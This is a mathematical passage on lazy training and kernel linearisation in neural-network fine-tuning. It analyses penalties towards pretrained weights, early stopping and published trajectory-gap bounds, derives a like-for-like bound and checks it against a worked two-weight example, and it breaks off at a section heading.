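Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study this dependence in diagonal linear networks, which are linear functions whose coefficients are products of weights, like uv. After pretraining, they reset the output weights so that the network's output starts at zero. The initial error is then the same whatever happened in pretraining, and only the scales of the weights differ. They prove that when the scales are large, gradient flow selects, from the many perfect fits, roughly the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, as a linearised model would. When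 the scales are small, it favours the smallest sum of absolute values, which concentrates the fit on a few inputs and is a sign of feature learning.

The relevant scale differs between coefficients. It grows with the size of the initial weights used in pretraining, the new output weights, and the coefficient that pretraining learned. A network can therefore be close to lazy on inputs that mattered in pretraining and far from lazy on the others.

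### Losses other than the squared loss

Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues covers any loss, convex or not, whose gradient with respect to the outputs is Lipschitz. It requires a fixed time horizon and a model with a locally Lipschitz gradient and zero initial output. Over that horizon, with output scale α, the weights move by O(1/α), the weights of the original and linearised models differ by O(1/α²), and their scaled outputs differ by O(1/α). A pretrained network can meet the zero-output condition if you subtract its initial predictions from its output and build them into the loss instead.

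For the squared loss, the term −2K0e always pulls the trajectories together. For a general loss, the corresponding term is K0 times a difference of loss gradients, which may push them apart. The theorem's bound on the gap must cover this case, so it grows like exp(M‖K0‖t), where M is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. After 50 steps of size 1/(M‖K0‖), this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem shows that training becomes lazy as α grows, but its bound is too large to be useful for a single fine-tuning run, where α = 1.

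### Bounds that hold for all time

Theorem 2.4 removes the time limit but adds two requirements. The loss must be strongly convex in the outputs, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic. The smallest singular value of J0, σ, must also be positive and large enough relative to β and the initial error.

The proof works by showing that the weights never get far enough to spoil the kernel. Within a distance σ/(2β) of θ0, the smallest singular value of J stays above σ/2, so every component of the error shrinks exponentially. The total distance travelled is then finite. For the squared loss at α = 1 it is at most 8‖J0‖R0/σ², and if that is less than σ/(2β) the weights never leave. In terms of κ and the condition number q = ‖J0‖²/σ², the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K0, the requirement is

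κ ≤ 1/(16q^(3/2)).

Under this condition the gap also stays bounded for all time. The equation for e can now keep its −2K0e term, which pulls the trajectories together at a rate of at least 2σ². If D is the largest kernel drift during training, then ‖e‖ ≤ DR0/σ² at every t, and substituting the proof's bounds on the distance and on J gives ‖e‖ ≤ 32q²κR0. This is consistent with the S²κ bound, because removing the error along the weakest eigenvector takes on the order of q steps.

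These conditions are demanding. In the uv example q = 1, so the theorem requires κ ≤ 1/16. Target 1.21 does not meet this condition, even though its gap never exceeds 3.3% of R0. With q = 100, the bound on the gap stays below 10% of R0 only if κ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A positive σ also requires linearly independent gradients on the training examples. There must therefore be at least as many trainable weights as examples, and a single duplicated input makes σ zero. In the language models of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, σ² is almost always close to zero. If the model cannot fit every label, Chizat and colleagues still prove convergence to a local minimum for large α, but without explicit constants.

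Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is not strongly convex. Its curvature falls to zero as the outputs grow, and with hard labels no finite output reaches its minimum. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) show that for fully connected and residual networks with random initial weights, the kernel cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit for all training time at any finite width. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stayed above a positive constant, the weights would have to grow without limit, and they use this to contradict the assumption that the kernel stays close to its limit.

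However, Plenk and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that wide networks can stay close to their linearisation for all time even if the loss is not strongly convex everywhere. The loss must have a positive definite Hessian in the network's outputs, and its squared gradient norm must lie between two constant multiples of the excess loss wherever the loss is no higher than a bound on its initial value. Cross-entropy meets these conditions if every class has a positive target probability, as with label smoothing, and the output for one class is fixed as a reference.

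All of these results assume full-batch gradients. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) add random noise that imitates mini-batches. Noise can carry the weights out of the ball even when the average gradient would not, so Oberweis and Cayci track when the weights first leave it. Until then, the expected excess loss falls exponentially, provided the loss is not too sharply curved in the directions of the noise. For large enough α, with high probability the weights never leave. The theorem bounds the training loss but not the gap to the linearised model, so it extends only the convergence half of Theorem 2.4 to mini-batch training.

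## A penalty towards the pretrained weights: the bound and its proof

Without a penalty, the loss has no term that keeps the weights near their pretrained values θ0, so bounds on the gap between the network and its linearisation either grow with training time or need a kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is well above zero. Adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ0‖² to the loss adds λ(θ − θ0) to the gradient, which pulls the weights back towards θ0 more strongly the further they move. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use this pull to bound the distance from θ0 for all time, and then to bound the gap between the two training trajectories.

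### Pulling towards θ0 instead of zero

Ordinary weight decay instead uses the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which pulls every weight towards zero. That suits random starting weights, but pretrained weights are already useful, and weight decay shrinks them even when the model fits the data. For example, the model f = uv with u = v = 1 fits a label of 1 exactly. A penalty towards θ0 leaves these weights unchanged, whereas weight decay with λ = 0.5 reduces both to 0.87 and the output to 0.75.

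Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed the penalty towards θ0 as the standard baseline for fine-tuning and called it L²-SP, with SP short for "starting point". A new output layer has no pretrained value to return to, so they let that layer decay towards zero. The general idea is older, since statisticians had long shrunk estimates towards chosen targets. Grachten and Chacón also used the same penalty on image networks in 2017, though they restarted the weights from random values.

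Using L²-SP instead of weight decay raised the accuracy of ResNet image classifiers from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On a general object dataset, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5% with 30 training images per class, and from 85.3% to 86.4% with 60. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, accuracy on the pretraining task had dropped by 24.1 points with weight decay but only 5.3 with L²-SP. Weighting each squared distance by an estimate of that weight's importance in pretraining did not further improve accuracy on the new tasks.

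To explain the effect, Li and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic around its minimum θ*. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h, the penalised solution is a weighted average of θ* and θ0, with coefficients h/(h + λ) and λ/(h + λ). The network's weights therefore move almost all the way to θ* in high-curvature directions (h ≫ λ) and stay near θ0 in flat ones (h ≪ λ).

Weight decay also fits poorly with linearisation. Its pull, λθ, equals λ(θ − θ0) + λθ0, so it adds a constant push away from θ0 towards the origin. Raising λ drives the weights towards zero, a distance ‖θ0‖ from where they started. In the uv model, decay alone shrinks the weights like e^(−λt) and the kernel u² + v² like e^(−2λt). *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari in which weight decay makes the kernel change with time even in an infinite-width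 limit. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual tangent-kernel analysis breaks down under weight decay. They also show that this can be an advantage. On a simple distribution in D dimensions, the best network with weight decay learns from a number of examples proportional to D, whereas the tangent kernel needs at least on the order of D².

### Early stopping as a penalty

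Stopping early also keeps the weights near θ0, and for the linearised model its effect can be compared exactly with that of a penalty. Along an eigenvector of K0 with eigenvalue μ, unpenalised gradient flow removes a fraction 1 − exp(−2μt) of the initial error by time t. Training to convergence with a penalty removes 2μ/(2μ + λ). With λ = 1/t the two fractions are similar. They are 9.5% and 9.1% at 2μt = 0.1, and 63% and 50% at 2μt = 1. They never differ by more than about 20 percentage points.

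Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove a statistical version of this for linear regression. With λ = 1/t, the expected squared error of the coefficients from gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that from ridge regression, for every t and any set of features. When the stopping time and λ are each chosen optimally, and the error is averaged over possible true coefficients, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. Their loss and penalty have different constants from those used here, but the relation λ = 1/t is the same.

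Stopping at time t also corresponds exactly to a penalty whose strength varies with direction, 2μ/(exp(2μt) − 1). This strength is close to 1/t in the slow directions, where the kernel's eigenvalue is small, and almost zero in the fast ones, where the eigenvalue is large.

A run of S steps of the size used in the lazy training theorems lasts for time t = S/(2L²), so it acts like a penalty of strength about 2L²/S. After 1,000 steps, this strength is L²/500. An explicit penalty much weaker than this will make little difference to the run.

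Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, ask why two to five passes over the data usually suffice for fine-tuning, and build a theory based on early stopping alone. For a sufficiently wide transformer on a regression task, they prove that stopping at the right time gives a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. The stopping time depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, the noise in the labels and the distance between the pretrained function and the target. That distance is unknown in practice, so the result is more useful for explaining why early stopping works than for choosing when to stop.

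### Switching the penalty off

A uniform penalty has a drawback that Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, set out to fix. A large λ holds back every layer and the model fits poorly, while a small λ restrains nothing. Their method, selective projection decay, penalises a layer only when

∇ℒ(θ)·(θ − θ0) > 0,

where ℒ is the squared loss without the penalty, or whatever other training loss is in use. The condition has a simple reading. Pulling the weights a little way back towards θ0 changes the loss in proportion to −∇ℒ·(θ − θ0). If the inner product is positive, the pull lowers the loss, and if it is negative, the pull raises it.

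Tian and colleagues also replace the learning rate in the pull with a ratio that measures how much farther from θ0 the latest step took the layer. With λ = 1, the method returns a selected layer to its previous distance from θ0 if the step increased that distance. For LoRA and similar methods, they decay the added parameters towards zero, because the network with zero added weight is the pretrained one. Ordinary weight decay on LoRA matrices therefore pulls the network's function towards its pretrained state.

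Rahimi Afzal and colleagues take over the switching condition but keep the ordinary strength λ. Their algorithm alternates a gradient step on the loss with a pull towards θ0, and skips the pull when the inner product is negative. For infinitely small steps this becomes

θ′(t) = −∇ℒ(θ(t)) − λ_t(θ(t) − θ0),

where λ_t is either λ or 0.

Under gradient flow, however, this rule rarely applies the penalty. Early in training, θ − θ0 is close to −t∇ℒ(θ0), so the inner product is about −t‖∇ℒ(θ0)‖² and the penalty is off. It stays off in the linearised model, because an eigenvector of K0 with eigenvalue μ and initial error ρ along it contributes −2ρ²e^(−2μt)(1 − e^(−2μt)) to the inner product, and this is never positive. A network that follows its linearisation closely therefore trains almost as if λ were zero. The rule matters when the weights overshoot, which can happen with large steps, momentum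 or mini-batches. The paper's experiments use AdamW, which has momentum, and there a larger λ did shorten the distance travelled.

### Theorem 1: the training error does not rise

Differentiating the squared error along the penalised flow gives

d/dt ‖f(θ) − y‖² = −‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² − λ_t ∇ℒ(θ)·(θ − θ0).

The loss gradient can only lower the error. The pull towards the pretrained weights lowers the error when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative, in which case the selective rule sets λ_t to zero. The error therefore never increases, as Theorem 1 states. The condition on the inner product is sufficient but not necessary, since the gradient term can lower the error by more than the pull raises it.

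Theorems 3 and 4 take λ to be constant, and a constant penalty may raise the training error for a while. Their proofs nevertheless cite Theorem 1. The gap is easy to close, because the proofs need only that the error never exceeds its initial value R0. Gradient flow on the penalised objective never increases that objective, which starts at R0² because the penalty is zero at θ0. Hence, writing d for ‖θ − θ0‖,

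‖f(θ) − y‖² + (λ/2)d² ≤ R0²

at all times. The error stays below R0 with a constant penalty too. The same line also bounds the distance, d ≤ R0√(2/λ), without any Lipschitz constant.

### Theorem 2: the distance from θ0

The weights' distance from θ0 grows at most as fast as the loss gradient can push them, less the pull of the penalty. The gradient has norm at most 2LR0, so

d′ ≤ 2LR0 − λd.

Multiplying by e^(λt) turns the inequality into d/dt(e^(λt)d) ≤ 2LR0e^(λt). Integrating from 0, where d = 0, and dividing by e^(λt) gives

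d(t) ≤ 2LR0 · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

For times much shorter than 1/λ, this bound is close to 2LR0t, the bound without a penalty. For long times it levels off at 2LR0/λ, the distance at which the penalty's pull balances the strongest possible push from the loss. For the selective rule, the paper replaces the last factor with the integral of e^(−(Λ_t − Λ_s)) over s from 0 to t, where Λ_t is the accumulated penalty strength. If the penalty never switches on, this integral equals t and the bound is again 2LR0t.

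Bounding the distance does not show that the weights converge, since they could keep moving inside the ball. Plenk and colleagues prove that, for very wide, randomly initialised networks, the speed of the weights falls exponentially with high probability over the starting weights, provided the penalty is positive and the loss is convex in the outputs.

### Theorem 3: the trajectory gap

The proof in Appendix D of the paper follows the outputs of the two models. For the network,

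d/dt f(θ(t)) = −2K(t)(f(θ(t)) − y) − λJ(θ(t))(θ(t) − θ0).

For the linearised model the proof uses

d/dt g(w(t)) = −2K0(g(w(t)) − y),

which has no penalty. Let e(t) = f(θ(t)) − g(w(t)). Subtracting the equations, then adding and subtracting 2K0(f(θ(t)) − y), gives

e′ = −2(K(t) − K0)(f(θ(t)) − y) − λJ(θ(t))(θ(t) − θ0) − 2K0e.

As in the unpenalised case, −2K0e can only shrink the gap, so the proof drops it. Taking norms leaves

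d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ 2‖K(t) − K0‖·‖f(θ(t)) − y‖ + λ‖J(θ(t))‖d(t).

The kernel drift is at most 2Lβd and the error at most R0, so the drift term is at most 4LβR0d. The gradient matrix has norm at most L, so the penalty term is at most λLd. Inserting the distance bound from Theorem 2 turns these into

- drift term: 8L²βR0² · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ
- penalty term: 2L²R0 · (1 − e^(−λt))

Their sum is b(1 − e^(−λt)), with

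b = 2L²R0(4βR0/λ + 1).

The 4βR0/λ in the bracket comes from kernel drift. The 1 comes from the pull on the network, which has no counterpart in the linearised model's equation. Integrating from 0 to t gives Theorem 3:

‖f(θ(t)) − g(w(t))‖ ≤ b(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ goes to zero, b grows without limit while the bracket shrinks. For small λt, the bracket is approximately λt²/2, so the drift part of the bound becomes (8L²βR0²/λ)(λt²/2) = 4L²βR0²t², which is the unpenalised bound. The penalty part becomes L²R0λt², which goes to zero.

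For long times the bound grows linearly, like b(t − 1/λ), but the true gap cannot exceed 2R0. Since b is at least 2L²R0, the theorem's bound is larger than 2R0 once t passes 1/λ + 1/L², so it adds nothing after that.

### Theorem 4: the threshold λ0

L and β hold only within the ball of radius r, so Theorem 3 applies only while the weights stay inside it. Theorem 2 caps the distance at 2LR0/λ, which is no larger than r if λ is at least

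λ0 = 2LR0/r.

Above this threshold the weights never leave the ball, and the bound holds for all t. Below it, the distance bound reaches r at

t = (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − λ/λ0)),

and the guarantee ends there. As λ goes to zero this time tends to 1/λ0 = r/(2LR0), the limit from the linear distance bound without a penalty.

Theorem 4 also simplifies the gap bound by dropping the subtracted term, which leaves bt. For λ ≥ λ0, the drift part 4βR0/λ is at most 2rβ/L, and the bound becomes

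‖f(θ(t)) − g(w(t))‖ ≤ 2LR0(2rβ + L)t.

This is the form in the proof in Appendix E of the paper. The main text and the conference slides by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues have the squared error R0² in place of R0. The squared version cannot be right, because measuring outputs and labels in units ten times larger, and rescaling time and λ to match, divides the gap by 10 but the squared bound by 100. With large enough units, the squared bound is smaller than the gap.

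### The thresholds in numbers

The example is again the uv model, with pretrained weights u = v = 1 and target 1.21, so R0 = 0.21 and β = 1. An exact fit lies at distance 0.14 from the pretrained weights. In a ball of radius r = 0.25 around them, the largest gradient norm is L = √2 + 0.25 ≈ 1.66, and λ0 ≈ 2.80. The table shows what a constant penalty guarantees and its effect once training has converged. The distances in the third and fourth columns are upper limits at convergence.

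| λ | Guaranteed time in the ball (Theorem 4) | Distance limit 2LR0/λ | Distance limit R0√(2/λ) | Actual distance | Initial error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | none | none | 0.141 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.44 | outside the ball | outside the ball | 0.117 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.63 | outside the ball | 0.210 | 0.099 | 31% |
| 3 | unlimited | 0.233 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 41% |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 70% |

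The weights stay inside the ball in every row, even at λ = 0, so in this example the threshold λ0 is a condition of the proof and doesn't mark a change in behaviour. The limit R0√(2/λ) keeps the weights in the ball from λ = 1.41, which is half of λ0. In general, this limit gives the threshold 2R0²/r², which is lower than λ0 whenever r exceeds R0/L. Any ball that contains an exact fit has a radius of at least R0/L.

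For λ = 3, Theorem 3 bounds the gap at t = 0.5 by 0.36, of which kernel drift contributes 0.08 and the penalty term 0.28. The simplified bound of Theorem 4 gives 0.76. With the squared error from the main text, it would give 0.16, which is smaller than the bound from Theorem 3 even though it is supposed to be looser.

### λ0 as a "sweet spot"

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read λ0 as a guide to choosing the penalty. A larger λ confines the weights to a smaller ball but may reduce performance, and they cite the lower accuracy at λ = 50 in their own experiments. They suggest that the "sweet spot" should be proportional to L and to the pretrained error, and inversely proportional to the radius in which the assumptions hold. They add that raising λ beyond the smoothness constant β brings diminishing returns, because of the 1 in b. According to the formula, diminishing returns instead begin at λ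 = 4βR0, where the two parts of the bracket are equal. In the uv example this is 0.84, well below λ0.

λ0 is a poor guide to performance, though, because nothing in its derivation measures how well the penalised model fits the task. The linearised model with the same penalty shows the cost. Suppose the ball has m times the minimum radius R0/L, so that λ0 = 2L²/m. The penalty then leaves a fraction 1/(1 + mμ/L²) of the error along an eigenvector of K0 with eigenvalue μ. With m = 1, half the error remains even if μ is as large as it can be, L². With m = 10 and μ = L²/100, 91% remains. Cutting that to 10% takes m = 900, so L and β would have to hold at 900 times the minimum radius.

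The lower threshold 2R0²/r², which equals 2L²/m², makes this less severe, since the same 10% then requires m = 30. With either threshold, the choice of λ depends on r, which depends on how quickly L and β grow away from θ0. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report estimates for a language model at growing distances from θ0, but these do not establish how quickly L and β grow, because they measure how the outputs respond to changes in the input, not in the weights.

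## What the penalised bound compares, and a like-for-like bound

Theorem 3 of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bounds the gap between a network trained on the squared loss plus the penalty and a linearised model trained on the squared loss alone. Much of the bound therefore comes from the penalty holding the network back, which is unrelated to how non-linear the network is.

### The missing penalty term

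The mismatch enters in equation 68 of the paper, which subtracts the linearised model's output velocity from the network's. The equation includes the network's penalty term, −λJ(θ(t))(θ(t) − θ0), but not the term λ(g(w(t)) − f(θ0)) that would also appear if the linearised model had the same penalty.

The effect appears in a model with one weight, f(θ) = θ, with θ0 = 0 and a single label of 1. This model is linear in its weight, so it equals its own linearisation. With λ = 2, the penalised copy settles at 0.5 and the unpenalised copy at 1, a gap of 0.5 even though the linearisation is exact.

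The bound also stays positive for an exactly linear network, because with β = 0 the constant b = 2L²R0(4βR0/λ + 1) reduces to 2L²R0. A sharper proof could not remove the 1 in the bracket, because the gap itself is nonzero for a linear network. If such a network has an initial error ρ along an eigenvector of K0 with eigenvalue μ, the gap along that eigenvector at convergence is ρλ/(2μ + λ), which approaches ρ as λ grows.

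As λ grows without limit, the network stays at θ0 while the linearised model trains freely, and Theorem 3's bound tends to 2L²R0t rather than to zero. For as long as the bound is informative, a penalty usually makes it worse. At λ = 0 the bound equals 4L²βR0²t², and any positive λ gives a larger value until at least t = 1/(2βR0). By then the bound for λ = 0 has reached R0/κ. If κ is at most 1/2, this is at least 2R0, which is more than the gap can ever be.

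The mismatch also affects the paper's next step, which replaces penalised fine-tuning with kernel ridge regression. The linearised model in Theorem 3 converges to kernel regression without a ridge, while a penalised one would converge to it with ridge λ/2. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues instead use a separate ridge σ, which they relate loosely to the number of training steps and fix at 10⁻⁴ in their experiments.

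The choice of ridge matters because they use the kernel's condition number, which they compute with this ridge, to predict how well fine-tuning will go. For one choice of layers on the grammar task CoLA, the condition number is 2,320. With λ = 5, one of the values they tried, the matching ridge is 2.5, and the condition number on the same 32 examples falls to about 1.09. The kernel of the full training set has larger eigenvalues, so the ridge would matter less there.

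### The gap cannot exceed 2R0

Since neither model's training error ever rises above R0, with or without the selective rule, their outputs are never more than 2R0 apart. This ceiling shows how long the theorems are informative. The simplified bound of Theorem 4, 2LR0(2rβ + L)t, reaches 2R0 at

t = 1/(L(L + 2rβ)).

That is at most two gradient steps of length 1/(2L²). In the uv example with target 1.21 and r = 0.25, the bound stops applying at t = 0.28, before the unpenalised network and its linearisation are furthest apart.

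The full bound of Theorem 3 lasts longer, but not past t = 1/λ + 1/L², or 2L²/λ + 2 steps. For λ ≥ λ0, that is at most rL/R0 + 2 steps. Without any penalty, the linear distance bound already guarantees that the weights stay in the ball for rL/R0 steps.

Theorem 4 shows that, above λ0, L and β are valid for all time. Its bound also grows linearly with time instead of quadratically, but this helps little because the bound passes 2R0 almost as soon as the linear phase begins. The permanent constants are more valuable, and a comparison between two penalised models can use them.

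### A bound with both models penalised

The bound derived here is a new calculation, not a published theorem. Let z(t) be the weights of a linearised model that starts at θ0 and trains with the same constant penalty as the network:

z′ = −2J0ᵀ(g(z) − y) − λ(z − θ0).

Let δ = θ − z be the difference between the two sets of weights. Subtracting this equation from the network's, and splitting f(θ) − g(z) into the same-parameter gap f(θ) − g(θ) plus J0δ, gives

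δ′ = −2(J(θ) − J0)ᵀ(f(θ) − y) − 2J0ᵀ(f(θ) − g(θ)) − (2J0ᵀJ0 + λI)δ.

The pull towards θ0 now appears only as −λδ, which draws the two models together. Two other terms drive them apart, and both vanish when β = 0. One is the change in the gradient matrix acting on the remaining error, with norm at most 2βR0d, where d is the network's distance from θ0. The other is the same-parameter gap, carried back to the weights by J0ᵀ, with norm at most Lβd². Dropping the helpful term −2J0ᵀJ0δ leaves

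d/dt ‖δ‖ ≤ 2βR0d + Lβd² − λ‖δ‖.

For λ ≥ λ0 the network stays in the ball and d is at most 2LR0/λ. Since ‖δ‖ starts at zero, it can never pass the level at which the right-hand side would be zero:

‖δ‖ ≤ (4LβR0²/λ²)(1 + L²/λ).

The trajectory gap is at most (β/2)d² + L‖δ‖. Inserting the limits on d and ‖δ‖ gives, at all times,

‖f(θ(t)) − g(z(t))‖ ≤ (βL²R0²/λ²)(6 + 4L²/λ).

This bound does not depend on time. It is zero for an exactly linear network and tends to zero as λ grows. The constant 6 cannot be improved, because the bound matches the actual gap in the uv example for large λ. There, the gap at convergence approaches 12R0²/λ², and the ball can be made small enough that L² is close to 2, so the bound approaches the same value.

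The proof also covers new inputs because it compares weights. On an input x, the gap is at most ‖∇f(x; θ0)‖·‖δ‖ + 2βₓL²R0²/λ², where βₓ is the smoothness constant of the network's output at x. Theorem 3 bounds the gap only on the training set.

### Repairing the proof of Theorem 3

The original proof works with outputs instead of weights, and it also gives a like-for-like bound once the linearised model has its penalty term. Let e = f(θ) − g(z). The two penalty terms then combine into −λe, plus a remainder caused by the curvature of the network:

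e′ = −2(K(t) − K0)(f(θ) − y) − λh − (2K0 + λI)e, where h = J(θ)(θ − θ0) − (f(θ) − f(θ0)).

The remainder h compares the network's actual change in output with the change that its current gradient would predict. By the smoothness condition, its norm is at most (β/2)d². With the same limits on the kernel drift and the error as before,

d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ 4LβR0d + (λβ/2)d² − λ‖e‖.

For λ ≥ λ0, the result is ‖e‖ ≤ 10βL²R0²/λ². This bound is smaller than the weight-based one when λ is below L², but it applies only to the training set.

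The other distance limit, R0√(2/λ), is better for weak penalties, and it keeps the weights in the ball from λ = 2R0²/r² upwards. It gives

‖e‖ ≤ (βR0²/λ)(1 + 4L√(2/λ)).

A penalty of strength 2L²/S acts on the linearised model much like stopping after S steps. For large S, this last bound is about 2κS^(3/2)R0. The unpenalised t^(3/2) bound after S steps is about 0.94κS^(3/2)R0, roughly half as large. The penalty therefore does not give a tighter guarantee than stopping early, but its guarantee does not depend on when training stops.

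### The uv example with a penalty

In the earlier example, f = uv has pretrained weights u = v = 1 and target 1.21. With a penalty, the network converges to weights u = v that satisfy 2u³ + (λ − 2.42)u = λ, and the linearised model converges to an output of 1 + 0.84/(4 + λ). For λ = 4, the penalised network's output is 1.109, the penalised linearised model's is 1.105 and the unpenalised linearised model's is 1.21. The table uses the ball of radius 0.25, for which λ0 ≈ 2.80.

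| λ | Network's final output | Linearised model, same penalty | Like-for-like gap | Bound (βL²R0²/λ²)(6 + 4L²/λ) | Gap to the unpenalised linearised model | Initial error left in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.210 | 1.210 | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.172 | 1.168 | 0.0039 | none | 0.038 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.109 | 1.105 | 0.0041 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.062 | 1.060 | 0.0020 | 0.0087 | 0.148 | 70% |
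| 40 | 1.019 | 1.019 | 0.00025 | 0.00048 | 0.191 | 91% |

At λ = 4 the gap that Theorem 3 bounds is about 25 times the like-for-like gap, and it grows with every increase in λ. Nearly all of the Theorem 3 gap comes from learning that the penalty prevented. The like-for-like bound is 16 times the actual like-for-like gap at λ = 4 and less than twice the actual gap at λ = 40.

As the penalty increases from zero, the like-for-like gap at convergence rises from zero and then falls. It is small under a weak penalty because both models nearly fit the label. During training, however, the gap peaks at 0.0068 without a penalty and never exceeds about 0.0041 with λ = 4.

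### The price of a small gap

The last column shows how a strong penalty keeps the network close to its linearisation. At λ = 40 the two models agree to within 0.00025, but the network has removed only 9% of its initial error. If the weights never moved, the two models would agree exactly, because both would still be the pretrained model.

How small must κ be for the penalty to allow learning while the bound still guarantees a small gap? Suppose the penalised linearised model should remove at least 90% of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. This requires λ ≤ 2μ/9. Suppose also that the gap should be at most 10% of R0. With the bound for weak penalties and λ = 2μ/9, the requirement is

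- κ ≤ 0.0017 if μ = L², the largest value an eigenvalue can have
- κ ≤ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ if μ = L²/100.

In the second case, L and β must also hold in a ball whose radius is 30 times the minimum, R0/L. These conditions are still severe, but unlike those of the all-time theorem for unpenalised training, they do not include a positive smallest eigenvalue. With a penalty, directions with tiny eigenvalues do not weaken the bound, because neither model learns much along them.

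Rahimi Afzal and colleagues compare the penalty with the output scaling of Chizat and colleagues. They argue that both produce lazy training but that the penalty keeps the weights much closer to θ0, since its distance bound does not grow with time. This comparison ignores how well each method fits the labels. Multiplying the outputs by α shortens the distance the weights must travel to fit the labels, so a lazy model can still fit them. The penalty leaves that distance unchanged and stops the weights before they cover it.

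Even when the network can still fit the labels, lazy training can make it much less accurate. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set α to 10⁷ and checked that every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs after training as before, a sign that the network had stayed linear. A VGG-11 network reached 61.7% test accuracy in this regime and 89.7% with ordinary training. A ResNet reached 56.7% and 91.0%, respectively.

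The lazy VGG-11 did not overfit either, since its training accuracy was only 61.0%. Chizat and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to poor conditioning. Much of the error lies along directions with small eigenvalues, where the linearised model learns very slowly. A penalty would leave a fraction λ/(2μ + λ) of the error along each eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, however long training lasts. Pretraining may give a kernel better suited to the task, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller in fine-tuning.

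### Earlier theory of penalised training

Kernel analyses of neural networks often leave penalties out. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that with a non-trivial penalty, the solution no longer lies in the small region around the starting weights where the linearisation holds. This is a sound objection to weight decay, but it does not apply to a penalty centred on the starting weights. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) points out that the ridge in kernel regression corresponds to this kind of penalty.

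Hu and colleagues prove the correspondence for discrete gradient descent on the linearised model. If the step size is small enough, the weights converge at an exponential rate to the kernel ridge solution. Their ridge, written λ², equals λ/2 in the units used here. They also show that a second method follows the same path. It adds one extra trainable number per training example to the network's output, scales it by their λ, and discards it at test time. These numbers absorb part of the error in each label, as the ridge does.

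The theorem covers only the linearised model, and Hu and colleagues assume that a wide network stays close to it. They found experimental support for this in a two-layer network and an 11-layer convolutional one, whose weights changed little, but they think their ResNet-34 was probably outside the kernel regime. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues later addressed this assumption for wide networks.

Two other works compare a finite network directly with penalised kernel regression, but both use weight decay. *Regularization Matters: A Nonparametric Perspective on Overparametrized Neural Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a ReLU network with one hidden layer and trains only that layer's weights. This is a different paper from the one by Wei and colleagues with the same main title. Hu, Wang and colleagues prove that if the inputs are uniformly distributed over a sphere and the network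 is wide enough, its predictions on the training set approach those of kernel ridge regression.

Weight decay does not break the linearisation in this architecture, as it normally would, because the gradient with respect to a hidden weight vector depends only on which inputs activate the unit. Shrinking the vector towards zero does not change which inputs those are, so the kernel stays the same. The proof tracks the distance from a shrunken copy of the starting weights and shows that this distance stays bounded. The argument does not carry over to networks that train several layers at once, because shrinking one layer changes the gradients of the others. Weight decay also shrinks the starting function to zero, which would erase a pretrained model.

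The theorem requires the number of training steps to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Hu, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the upper limit is unnecessary, and one of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained networks with two hidden layers to tell handwritten fives from eights, with noise added to the labels. The test error began to rise after about 10,000 steps without weight decay, but was still flat after 50,000 steps with it. They also describe Nitanda and Suzuki's related analysis of stochastic gradient descent with a penalty, which requires a width exponential in the number of examples.

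*Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest published counterpart to a like-for-like bound. It applies the same penalty strength to a two-layer ReLU network and to the kernel model, and proves that the two agree on the training set to any chosen accuracy ε, with high probability over the random starting weights. The width must be at least about n⁴D/(Λ0⁴ε), where D is the input dimension and Λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, and the penalty can be at most about one over the square root of the width.

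These conditions allow only a very small penalty. For 1,000 examples with 100 input features, the factor n⁴D alone is 10¹⁴, so the penalty strength can be at most about 10⁻⁷. With a ridge that small, kernel ridge regression fits the training labels almost exactly, as it would with no ridge. The theorem therefore does not cover penalties strong enough to restrain training.

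## What width and pretraining contribute

The bounds so far take L, β and R0 as given. Liu and colleagues split κ = βR0/L² into the initial error R0 and the ratio β/L², which measures how curved the network is relative to its gradients. In theory, κ might be small for a real network because great width can shrink the ratio and pretraining on a closely related task can shrink R0.

### Why wide random networks are nearly linear

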